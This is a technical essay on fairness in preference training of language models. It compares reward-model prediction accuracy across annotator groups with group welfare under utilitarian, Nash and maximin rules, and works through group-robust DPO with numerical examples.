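# Fairness in Reward-Model Accuracy and Fairness in Group Welfare

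## Reward models, policies and groups of annotators

In preference training, a developer shows people two responses to the same prompt, records which one they choose, and adjusts the language model to produce more responses of the chosen kind. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the release of ChatGPT made it widely known. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats it as one component of post-training, which also includes training the model to imitate good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

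Annotators do not all want the same thing, and training can treat some groups of them unfairly in two ways. The reward model may predict one group's choices less accurately than another's. Or it may predict every group's choices well, but the policy trained with it may still give answers that leave one group dissatisfied. These problems arise at different steps of training, and either can occur without the other.

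### From choices to a reward model

Training starts from a model that already follows instructions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on good answers. Annotators then compare responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from several language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is good to check the latest sources. The annotator chose the second response. Developers rely on comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

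A reward model turns such choices into numbers. Developers often build it from a language model by removing the layer that predicts the next word and adding one that outputs a single score, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. Nobody observes the true scores, only the choices, so the fitting needs an assumption that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

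In words, the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and the logistic function σ converts that difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, or equivalently minimising the log-loss:

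Loss(r) = −(average over comparisons of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))

Here y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. A comparison adds 0.31 to the sum if the model scores the chosen response one point higher, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response one point lower.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt does not change its result. A reward model therefore has no natural zero, which makes it hard to compare how satisfied two groups are.

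*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out the usual interpretation of the probability in the formula. The randomness comes from drawing an annotator at random from the population, and annotators' biases follow a logistic distribution around a common score. This allows annotators to disagree, but their views must form a single peak on one shared scale, so the assumption does not fit a population split into two groups with opposite tastes.

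### From the reward model to a policy

The language model in training is, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a policy: a rule π that gives each possible response a probability. The last step adjusts it to earn high reward without moving far from the model π₀ with which training began:

maximise over π: (average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalizes drift from π₀. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's responses, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. β sets how strong the penalty is. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already contains this penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, justify it on the grounds that the reward model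 is accurate only on responses resembling those it was fitted to, and that without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers. Liu and colleagues' survey adds that an unrestrained policy may exploit the reward model's errors instead of improving.

The problem has an exact solution, which shows what β does:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If two responses were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy gives the higher-reward response 73% of the time when β = 1 and 98% of the time when β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, the probability of giving the highest-reward response approaches 100%, however small its lead.

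The procedure works well by the labelers' own standards. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, labelers preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the developers measured quality mainly by asking their own labelers, so the result depends on who those labelers were.

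Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the exact solution for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy, as β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses' rewards are subtracted, so substituting the expression into the Bradley-Terry log-loss leaves a loss that contains only the policy and can be minimised by ordinary gradient training. Training raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. The policy thus serves as an implicit reward model, whose score for a response reflects how much more likely that response has become since training began.

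### What counts as a group

A group is any set of people whose preferences a developer wants to track together. Often somebody has recorded who belongs to it. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) mentions demographics, ethnicities and company teams, and country is another common choice. Members of a recorded group may still disagree, so a "group preference" is an average over its members.

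When annotators have no group labels, groups can be found by clustering the data. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this with an expectation-maximisation algorithm that keeps one reward model per cluster. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the cluster whose model best explains that person's choices, refits each model on the choices of the annotators in its cluster, and repeats. In a test with 60 training users from two groups, every user was in the right cluster after the fourth iteration. The test was easy because GPT-4 simulated the annotators using prompts that described sharply different tastes.

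Real data may not allow such a clean separation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the distribution of hidden annotator types, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can in general learn from anonymous comparisons which response has the highest average reward across types. Knowing that the same person made two of the choices is enough for an approximate correction.

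### The running example

Suppose 80% of an assistant's users belong to a majority group and 20% to a minority, and a prompt has three possible responses. Response A might be a detailed answer, B a terse one and C something in between. A response's utility for each group is how satisfied a member of that group is with it.

| Response | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
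| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The policy may mix responses. A group's utility, U_g, is then the average of its numbers in the table, weighted by how often the policy gives each response. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time yields 0.5 for each group, which is worse for both than always giving C. One that gives A 70% of the time and C otherwise yields 0.88 for the majority and 0.18 for the minority. The policy answers every user alike, without information about the user's group. The example omits the KL penalty, so the outcome depends on the table and not on the starting model's responses. It also assumes that 0.6 means the same degree of satisfaction in both groups, which comparisons alone could not establish.

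### One pooled reward model or one for each group

The default is to put everyone's comparisons together and fit a single reward model. What that model learns follows from the log-loss. Consider one pair of responses. Let p_g be the chance that a member of group g prefers the first, w_g the group's share of the comparisons, and q the probability that the reward model assigns to that choice. The average loss is

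−(p̄ · log q + (1 − p̄) · log(1 − q)), where p̄ = Σ w_g · p_g

The loss depends on the groups only through p̄, the share-weighted mixture of their preferences, and is smallest where p̄ / q = (1 − p̄) / (1 − q), that is, at q = p̄. Chakraborty and colleagues prove the same for any number of groups. Each group's weight is its share of the comparisons, not of the eventual users, so a group that supplies little of the data has little weight even if it makes up much of the public.

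In the running example, if each group chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with the table's utilities as rewards, majority members prefer A to B 73% of the time and minority members 27% of the time. The rate across both groups is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, or 64%. A pooled model that predicts 64% is 9 percentage points off for the majority and 37 points off for the minority. More data from the same population would not help, because predicting 64% already minimizes the expected loss.

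Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not in general a Bradley-Terry model, so with three or more responses a single reward model may only approximate even the mixed choice probabilities. In the example, these probabilities imply a reward gap of 0.20 between A and C and 0.39 between C and B. A single set of scores would then require a gap of 0.59 between A and B, but the mixed probabilities imply 0.57. This misfit is trivial here, since the best pooled fit misses each mixed probability by roughly 0.2 percentage points, and the large error for the minority comes from averaging.

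Pooling also discards some information about how much people care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that a pooled model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to the alternatives, and not by average utility. They imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, while a minority badly needs the information. If each person picks the response they prefer, slight and desperate preferences count equally, and the assistant learns to leave the grant out. The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the annotators saw. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and found that changing how often each option appears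 in comparisons could alter the ranking in 306 of them.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on choices from two simulated groups and varied the ratio of users to measure how the model's accuracy for the minority changed as its share fell. At 1:1, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices correctly and 70% of the other's. At 2:1, its accuracy was 73% for the majority and 49% for the minority. At 10:1, it was 72% and 42%, so the model did worse than chance for the minority. Overall accuracy can hide this decline completely, since weighting the two groups by size gives 69% at both 1:1 and 10:1.

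The alternative is to give each group its own reward function. *MiCRo* (2025) describes the population as a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one per subpopulation, with weights that vary with the prompt. Ramesh and colleagues keep a single network but add the group's name or description to the prompt, so that the same response can score differently for different groups. Interconnects' *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment* suggests collecting features of each rater with a sign-in form and using them as inputs to the reward model. Shirali and colleagues point out that fully separate models require more computation to train and more storage. A small group may also supply too few comparisons to fit its own model well.

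### Where unfairness can enter

Unfairness in prediction arises when the reward model is fitted. One cause is pooling data from different groups. Another is scarce or noisy data from one group, which can still cause unfairness when each group has its own model. Worst-group training addresses unfairness at this stage by minimising the largest of the groups' prediction losses.

Unfairness in the decision enters when the developer chooses the policy. Even a developer who has learned the running example's table without error must still choose A, B, C or some mixture for a shared policy, and better predictions would not determine which. Chakraborty and colleagues note that learning a separate reward function for each group, as their method does, does not by itself align a single model with all the groups. Someone must also choose a rule for weighing one group's satisfaction against another's.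 That choice is easy to overlook with a pooled reward model, because the log-loss has already merged the groups in proportion to the comparisons each supplied, and the policy step receives only one score per response.

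## Two meanings of fairness and a case where they part

Accuracy fairness measures unfairness in prediction, while welfare fairness measures unfairness in the decision. A reward model can pass every test of accuracy fairness even though the policy trained on it gives one group nothing, and it can fail such a test without harming anyone.

### Accuracy fairness

Let L_g(r) be the average log-loss of reward model r on the comparisons made by group g. Accuracy fairness means that no group's loss is much larger than another's. A developer can pursue it by minimizing the largest group loss, max_g L_g(r), or by reducing the gap between the largest and smallest group losses, max_g L_g(r) − min_g L_g(r).

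In the running example's choice between A and B, a pooled reward model that predicts 64% of people prefer A has a loss of 0.60 on the majority's choices and 0.86 on the minority's, so the worst loss is 0.86 and the gap is 0.26. Separate models that give each group its true probability have a loss of 0.58 on both groups' choices. This loss is above zero because members of the same group sometimes choose differently; for example, 27% of the majority's choices go to B.

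That irreducible loss can differ between groups. If minority members preferred B only 55% of the time, no reward model could bring their loss below 0.69, while the majority's could stay at 0.58. Minimising the worst loss would leave this gap in place. A developer could equalise the losses only by predicting the majority's choices less well, which would help nobody. A remaining gap therefore does not prove that the reward model is at fault, and minimising the worst loss is usually more sensible than equalising losses.

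### Welfare fairness

Welfare fairness is the aim that the policy leave no group much less satisfied than it need be. Making this precise takes a welfare function, which combines the groups' utilities into one number. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, use the form

W = Σ w_g · φ(U_g)

where w_g is the group's share of the population and φ is an increasing, concave function. Concavity means that each further gain in a group's utility adds less to the total. With φ equal to the square root and two groups of the same size, utilities of 2 and 2 give a total of 1.41 and utilities of 1 and 3 give 1.37, so the equal outcome wins although the plain average is 2 in both cases.

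The formula rests on a thought experiment that the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls made famous. A person chooses how to arrange society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who in it they will be. Liang and Lu split this uncertainty into two lotteries, one that assigns the person to a group and another that settles everything else about them. If φ is a straight line, the person is indifferent to the risk of landing in the worse-off group, and the formula gives the utilitarian rule. The more φ curves, the more the person dislikes that risk, and as this aversion grows toward infinity, the formula approaches the maximin rule. Because φ applies to each group's average, inequality inside a group does not count against a policy.

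Raising the lowest utility does not always make utilities equal. Suppose response B did not exist and C were worth 0.7 to the majority and 0.6 to the minority. Under maximin, the policy would always give C because no other available response is worth more to the minority, and the gap of 0.1 would remain. A response worth 0.5 to each group would close the gap but leave both groups worse off.

### The alpha-fair family

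Among the many concave functions available, one family recurs in economics and engineering. Alpha-fairness has a single parameter, α ≥ 0, that sets the aversion to inequality:

W_α = Σ w_g · U_g^(1−α) / (1 − α), for α ≠ 1

W_1 = Σ w_g · log U_g, for α = 1

At α = 0 this is the population-weighted average, the utilitarian rule. At α = 1 it is the Nash welfare function, and as α goes to infinity the best policy approaches the maximin one. A small increase in a group's utility raises the total in proportion to w_g / U_g^α. If two groups are the same size and one has half the utility of the other, a small gain for the poorer group counts the same as an equal gain for the richer group at α = 0, twice as much at α = 1, four times as much at α = 2 and about a thousand times as much at α = 10.

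Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) point out in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* that the utilities have to be positive, and suggest adding a constant to the scale if necessary. For α below 1, the formula still works when a utility is zero. For α of 1 or more, a group with zero utility makes the total minus infinity, so a policy that gives any group zero utility cannot be optimal if another policy avoids this.

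The family goes back to Anthony Atkinson's 1970 paper on measuring income inequality. Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017) recount how he arrived at it in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*. Atkinson held that any measure of inequality rests on some notion of social welfare and that economists should state that notion openly. He then required that measured inequality stay the same when everyone's income rises by the same percentage. Only a power function meets this requirement, and its exponent expresses the degree of inequality aversion. Atkinson applied the function to incomes. Applying it to utilities, as here, makes the curvature purely a judgement about inequality between groups, because the utilities already reflect how much each group benefits from a response.

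Network engineers reached the same formula while studying how to share bandwidth. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, wanted a compromise between fairness to users and full use of the network. In one of their examples, a long connection crosses two links and two short connections cross one link each. If each link has a capacity of 1, maximising total traffic gives the long connection nothing, because each unit it sends displaces one unit from each short connection. At α = 1, the long connection gets 1/3 and the short connections get 2/3 each. Under maximin, all three get 1/2, and total traffic is 1.5, compared with the maximum of 2. Mo and Walrand prove that the allocation approaches the maximin one as α grows. Their definition already gives each user a weight, as the group version does with population shares.

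Later work gave reasons to prefer this family to others. Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010), in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, derived it as a special case of measures that satisfy five axioms, and offered an interpretation of the common claim that a larger α is fairer. *Network iso-elasticity and weighted alpha-fairness* (2013) shows that, in many settings, weighted alpha-fair functions are the only ones under which every user's bandwidth grows in proportion to the network's capacity, a result that parallels Atkinson's argument about rescaling. For groups of users, the practical benefit is that multiplying all utilities by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged. Moving the zero point does change it, and pairwise comparisons do not determine where zero lies. None of these arguments determines α, which remains a choice about how much average satisfaction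 to give up for the worse-off group.

### Exact predictions and a minority with nothing

Now suppose the developer has learned the utilities in the running example perfectly. Response A gives the majority a utility of 1 and the minority 0, B does the reverse, and C gives each group 0.6. Each group has its own reward model, and every predicted probability is correct. There is also no accuracy gap. The average loss over all pairs is 0.635 for both groups, because the majority's utilities differ by 1, 0.4 and 0.6 across the three pairs of responses and the minority's differ by the same amounts in another order.

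Under the utilitarian rule, A scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, C scores 0.60 and B scores 0.20. Mixing responses cannot raise the average above A's score, so the policy always gives A, and the minority's utility is 0. Better data could not improve this outcome, because the reward models contain no errors. A group-conditioned policy, which is told each user's group, could give A to the majority and B to the minority.

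Changing α changes the outcome while the predictions stay the same:

| Welfare function | Mixture | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (utilitarian) | always A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| α = 0.5 | 79% A, 21% C | 0.914 | 0.129 | 0.757 |
| α = 1 (Nash) | 50% A, 50% C | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| α = 2 | 28% A, 72% C | 0.710 | 0.435 | 0.655 |
| α → ∞ (maximin) | always C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

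The row for α = 1 takes a few lines to derive. B plays no part in the best mixture. Replacing equal amounts of A and B with C benefits both groups, and mixing B with C costs the large group more than it gives the small one. Let p be the probability of A and 1 − p that of C. The majority then gets 0.6 + 0.4p and the minority gets 0.6(1 − p), so the developer maximises

0.8 · log(0.6 + 0.4p) + 0.2 · log(0.6(1 − p))

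Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.32 / (0.6 + 0.4p) = 0.2 / (1 − p). Multiplying out gives 0.32 − 0.32p = 0.12 + 0.08p, so p = 0.5. The majority gets 0.80 and the minority 0.30.

Mo and Walrand's definition of fairness can be used to check the answer. At α = 1, no alternative may produce a positive total of percentage changes in utility, with each change weighted by the group's share. Moving from this mixture to always giving A raises the majority's utility by 25% and lowers the minority's by 100%, so the weighted total is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 = 0. Moving to B lowers the majority's utility by 100% and raises the minority's by 233%, for a weighted total of about −33%.

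The same derivation for any positive α gives a ratio of majority to minority utility of (8/3)^(1/α). The ratio is 2.67 at α = 1 and 1.63 at α = 2, and it approaches 1 only as α goes to infinity. At α = 10, the utilities are still 0.62 for the majority and 0.57 for the minority. Group size also affects the utilities under an inequality-averse rule, except in the maximin limit. If the minority made up 1% of users instead of 20%, its utility at α = 2 would drop from 0.435 to 0.11.

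Behind a veil of ignorance, someone who does not know which group they will join sees A as a lottery with an 80% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of 0, and C as a certain 0.6. A person indifferent to risk takes the lottery. If the policy always had to give the same response, the preferred response would switch from A to C at α = 0.56, a fairly mild aversion to inequality. Because the policy can mix responses, it shifts gradually instead, as the table shows.

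Atkinson's method also expresses the inequality in each row as a loss in average utility. He asked what income, given equally to everyone, would be as good as the actual distribution. For utilities of 0.80 and 0.30 at α = 1, the equivalent equal utility is 0.80^0.8 × 0.30^0.2, or 0.66. A developer with this aversion to inequality would accept a fall in average utility from 0.70 to 0.66 in exchange for equality, but not a fall to 0.60, and so prefers the mixture to always giving C.

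The utilitarian result is consistent with its own premises. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites Harsanyi's proof that a social preference must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if it obeys the standard axioms of choice under risk and is indifferent whenever every individual is. Someone who rejects A in the example has to reject at least one of these conditions, usually by holding that the risk of being born into the losing group is unlike an ordinary gamble. With the same three responses, the utilitarian rule would favour C over A if the minority's share exceeded 40%.

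On a single prompt the minority loses completely, but an assistant answers many prompts, and a minority could win some of them. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how often this would happen. In their model, each group has a list of weights on the features of an outcome, everyone reports these weights truthfully, and the machine decides by the population-weighted average. They found that the minority wins a smaller fraction of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and that the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. In this model, a minority of 20% whose weights are at right angles to the majority's wins about 16% of disputes. At an angle of 150 degrees, where the groups want nearly opposite things, it wins about 6%. The model assumes identical preferences within each group and evenly spread cases, so the exact percentages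 matter less than the cause, which is that averaging gives the minority less than its proportional share even when everyone's preferences are represented accurately.

Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for the same effect in human choices. They fitted a separate preference model to each of 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences over language-model responses, and treated the fitted preferences as the annotators' true preferences. Even the policy with the highest average welfare left some annotators worse off than a random choice between the two responses would have. Setting a floor on every annotator's welfare removed this harm but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this loss came from a small number of people whose preferences could be accommodated only by greatly reducing everyone else's welfare. The highest floor that everyone can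 meet at once is the maximin value.

The experiment uses the same fitted preferences as both the input and the standard of judgement, so prediction error cannot explain the harm. This isolates the effect of aggregation. The experiment cannot show how many of the annotators would really have been dissatisfied. The fitted preferences use only 15 features of each response, and Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that 15 are enough in practice.

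### Unequal accuracy that harms nobody

The reverse case needs two more responses, D and E. D is worth 0.1 to the majority and 0.2 to the minority, and E is worth 0.2 to the majority and 0.1 to the minority. Both are poor, and everyone prefers C to either.

Suppose the majority's reward model is exact but the minority's has D and E the wrong way round. The five responses form ten pairs. The majority's model orders all ten correctly and the minority's orders nine, so ranking accuracy is 100% for the majority and 90% for the minority. The policy does not change, because C still beats D and E in predicted utility for both groups, and a developer who maximises any of the welfare functions in the table would replace either response with C. Under maximin both groups still get 0.6. Even if the minority's model scored E at 0.59 when its true value is 0.1, the policy would still never give E.

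Suppose instead that the minority's model swaps B and C, scoring C at 1 and B at 0.6. It still orders nine of the ten pairs correctly, but the developer now believes that the minority is fully satisfied with C and can tolerate some A. Under maximin, with p again the probability of A, the predicted utilities 0.6 + 0.4p and 1 − p are equal at p = 2/7, and the developer expects 0.71 for each group. The majority does get 0.71, but the minority, whose true utility from C is 0.6, gets only 0.43. The two reward models have the same ranking accuracy but lead to different outcomes, because the earlier error affected only responses that the policy would never give, while this one affects C, the response on which the minority depends.

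Liang and Lu prove a general result about a related conflict. They define statistical fairness as a parity constraint on decisions, such as equalized odds, which requires that people with the same need be treated at the same rate regardless of group. In their example, 90% of one group and 10% of another, equally large group need a medical treatment, and an algorithm can observe only group membership. Treating everyone in the first group and no one in the second gives the right decision for 90% of each group. Under equalized odds, both groups must be treated at the same rate, and correct decisions then average only 50% across the two. The more averse to inequality a planner is, the more the planner loses from the constraint.

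Liang and Lu then show that, for each of four common parity constraints, no rule for choosing algorithms can match both accuracy maximisation under the constraint and group welfare maximisation on every population. The two approaches can agree on particular populations. For example, if 90% of both groups needed treatment, treating everyone would satisfy both. Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for alpha-fairness. In one of their scenarios, selection would harm a third of a disadvantaged group, as when a borrower who cannot repay a mortgage faces eviction. As α grows, the share of the group that the welfare-maximising policy selects rises towards two-thirds but goes no higher, regardless of the rate needed for parity with other applicants. These results concern parity in decisions rather than a reward model's losses, so they support the running example only by analogy.

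### Separating conflict from error

When a group ends up dissatisfied, the developer will want to know how much of the dissatisfaction better predictions could remove. Fix a welfare function and compare three policies: the one that would be best for group g alone, the one that truly maximises the welfare function, and the one that training actually produced. Call them π_g, π_W and π̂. The group's shortfall from its own best policy then splits in two:

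U_g(π_g) − U_g(π̂) = [U_g(π_g) − U_g(π_W)] + [U_g(π_W) − U_g(π̂)]

The first bracket is the conflict part, which the group loses because the policy must also serve others. It is never negative, since no policy is better for the group than its own best. The second bracket is the error part, the difference between the outcome that the welfare function calls for and the outcome obtained. Under maximin, the reward model that swaps B and C for the minority gives these figures:

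| Group | Own best | Maximin optimum | Obtained | Conflict part | Error part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 0.6 | 0.714 | 0.4 | −0.114 |
| Minority | 1 | 0.6 | 0.429 | 0.4 | 0.171 |

The majority's error part is negative because the developer's mistake about the minority benefits the majority. Errors cannot benefit every group at once, because if every group did better under π̂ than under π_W, π̂ would score higher on the welfare function and π_W would not be the optimum.

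A mistake can also favour the minority. Suppose the developer uses the utilitarian rule and the majority's reward model scores A at 0.7 when its true value is 1. The model still orders every pair correctly, but A's predicted average falls to 0.56, below C's 0.60, so the policy gives C and the minority gets 0.6. If the majority's reward model were corrected, the minority would get 0, so the minority's error part is −0.6.

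In the central case, with exact predictions and the utilitarian rule, the minority's shortfall of 1 comes entirely from conflict, and the majority has no shortfall. Under maximin, each group's conflict part is 0.4. The conflict part therefore depends on the welfare function as well as on people's tastes, so the developer has to use the same function in both brackets. If the developer judged a utilitarian policy against the maximin optimum, the minority would have an "error" of 0.6 even though every prediction was right. The error part includes both the reward model's mistakes and any failure of training to find the best policy for the predicted utilities, because π̂ reflects both.

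## Training a reward model for its worst-predicted group

When prediction errors cause a group's dissatisfaction, the obvious remedy is to predict that group's preferences better. Ordinary training weights each group by its share of the comparisons, whereas worst-group training minimises the highest loss of any group. This method is called group distributionally robust optimisation because the model has to do well on the least favourable mixture of the groups, not only on the mixture in the training data. Researchers had used it for image classification and for pretraining language models on many topics before Ramesh and colleagues applied it to direct preference optimisation in 2024.

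### A game between a model and a set of weights

The largest of several losses is also the largest weighted average that one can form from them, since the average peaks when all the weight sits on the worst group. Worst-group training therefore solves

minimise over r: (maximum over λ of Σ λ_g · L_g(r))

where L_g(r) is the loss on group g's comparisons and the weights λ_g are at least zero and add up to 1. These weights are separate from the groups' shares of the data, w_g, which stay fixed. The formula describes a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the model to make the weighted loss small and the other chooses the weights to make it large.

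At an equilibrium of the game, only groups with the highest loss have positive weight, and the model is the best fit to the data under those weights. Worst-group training is therefore ordinary training with a particular set of group weights, and the hard part is finding them. If no reweighting of the data gives a useful model, worst-group training will not find one either.

### GR-DPO step by step

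In DPO the policy doubles as the reward model, so the game runs directly between the policy and the weights. GR-DPO, the form of the method that uses the DPO loss, starts from some set of group weights and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group g with probability N_g / N, its share of the N comparisons. Then draw one of its comparisons and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply λ_g by exp(η · (N / N_g) · ℓ), where η is a step size.
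3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the policy's parameters by a gradient step on ℓ, scaled by λ_g · N / N_g. If the parameters leave the allowed region, move them back to its nearest point.

The factor N / N_g makes up for how rarely the algorithm draws a small group. The algorithm draws a group with 20% of the data one time in five, so it weights each of that group's comparisons by five.

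Suppose the majority supplies 80% of the comparisons, both groups' weights are 0.5, η is 0.1, and the model gives a 74% chance that people prefer the first of two responses. If the next comparison comes from a minority member who chose the second response, the loss is 1.35. The update multiplies the minority's weight by exp(0.1 × 5 × 1.35), or 1.96, and renormalising brings it to 0.66. If the comparison had instead come from a majority member who chose the first response, the loss would have been 0.30 and the majority's weight would have risen only to 0.51. Because every update multiplies the previous weight, the weights reflect each group's losses over the whole run.

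DPO makes larger adjustments for wrongly ranked pairs. GR-DPO also multiplies each adjustment by a weight that is the same for every comparison in a group. This weight is larger for groups with a history of high losses, so their comparisons change the parameters more, even when the current pair is easy.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss approaches the lowest attainable one at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps:

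(expected worst-group loss after T steps) − (lowest attainable) ≤ C · √(N / (N_min · T))

N_min is the size of the smallest group, and C depends on the number of groups and on bounds for the loss, its gradient and the parameters. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound. If the smallest group's share falls from 20% to 5%, reaching the same bound takes four times as many steps. Sampling every group equally often would replace N / N_min with the number of groups, which gives a better bound when one group is tiny. Ramesh and colleagues chose proportional sampling because it was numerically more stable.

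The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, bounded, and limited in slope, and that the parameters come from a bounded convex set. These conditions hold if training changes only the last layer of the network, because a response's log-probability is then a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant. They do not hold in general when training also changes earlier layers, as it usually does. The theorem also applies to the average of the parameters over all T steps, but the published algorithm returns the parameters from the last step.

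### The 2024 experiments

Ramesh and colleagues tested both GR-DPO and GR-IPO, which applies the same group weighting to a different loss. When the data contain only one choice for each pair, DPO can push the predicted probability of that choice towards 100%, and the KL penalty then no longer restrains the policy. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) avoids this with a squared loss that is smallest when the two responses' log-probability ratios differ by 1/(2β).

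Ramesh and colleagues ran synthetic tests with two groups, eight possible responses and 300 comparisons, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The groups differed in size (20% and 80%), in the kinds of response pairs they compared, or in both. The kind of pair matters because two responses are easier to tell apart when their rewards differ more. The tests compared the robust methods, GR-DPO and GR-IPO, with plain DPO and IPO and with versions that weight each comparison in inverse proportion to its group's size. The robust methods had the lowest worst-group loss in all three scenarios. Weighting by group size came close when the groups differed only in size, but it could not help when they were equally large and one was harder to learn.

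These tests also measured "reward error". For each group, Ramesh and colleagues took the response that the fitted model scored highest and calculated how far its true reward fell short of the best available. They reported the largest shortfall among the groups. Reward error measures outcomes, but in the main tests the model chose a response for each group separately, so neither group had to give anything up for the other. The two groups also wanted the same things, since multiplying out the published formulas gives every response the same true reward in both groups. Only the order of the features differed, and unfairness arose because one set of parameters could not fit both orderings.

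One supplementary test comes closer to a real conflict. The two groups' true rewards differ but their features are the same, so the policy has to pick the same response for both. When the groups also compared different kinds of pairs, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO but a higher worst-group reward error. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and GR-DPO had the lowest reward error of all the methods in the same test. Better prediction for the worst-off group can evidently come with worse choices, though this happened with only one of the two losses.

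The test on real data used Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 survey questions with the distribution of answers in each country. Five countries served as groups:

| Country | Questions |
|---|---|
| Japan | 712 |
| Nigeria | 572 |
| Egypt | 570 |
| India | 376 |
| China | 309 |

Each prompt asked for the opinion of people in a named country on a multiple-choice question. Ramesh and colleagues first trained the model for one pass to give the country's most popular answer. They then built comparisons by pairing that answer with another option chosen at random, and trained one copy with IPO and another with GR-IPO. The real-data test did not include GR-DPO. Training used LoRA, which fits small additional matrices instead of changing all the weights. Because they applied LoRA to every layer, the convergence theorem did not apply.

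Over five seeds, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than IPO and ordered more pairs correctly for the worst-predicted country. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. Ramesh and colleagues plot these results but give no table of values. With 10% of the data held back for testing, each country's accuracy is based on roughly 31 to 71 questions, so one question changes it by one to three percentage points.

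The two groups that gained the most weight were already the worst predicted before preference training began. If the numbering in the plots follows the order in which Ramesh and colleagues list the countries, these groups were Egypt, which has the third-largest sample, and Japan, which has the largest. In that case, scarce data would not explain the gap, and weighting by sample size would have made it worse.

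These tests measured prediction, counting the model as correct when it ranked a country's most popular option above another one. Nobody asked people in Egypt or Japan whether they were satisfied with the model's responses. The test also required no compromise between the countries, because the prompt named the country and the model could give a different answer for each. For such group-conditioned policies, Ramesh and colleagues prove that applying the worst-group criterion at the policy step, rather than the reward-model step, leads to the same training loss.

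### One pooled model for two opposed groups

The two groups' interests conflict when a single model has to serve both without knowing which group a user belongs to. Suppose 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority prefer the first of two responses, and the groups supply 80% and 20% of the comparisons. Ordinary training gives a prediction equal to the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Worst-group training chooses the prediction q that minimizes the larger of the two groups' losses. Raising q towards 0.9 lowers the majority's loss and raises the minority's, so the best q is the one where the losses are equal, q = 0.5.

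| Training | Prediction | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.74 | 0.406 | 1.242 | 0.573 |
| Worst-group | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

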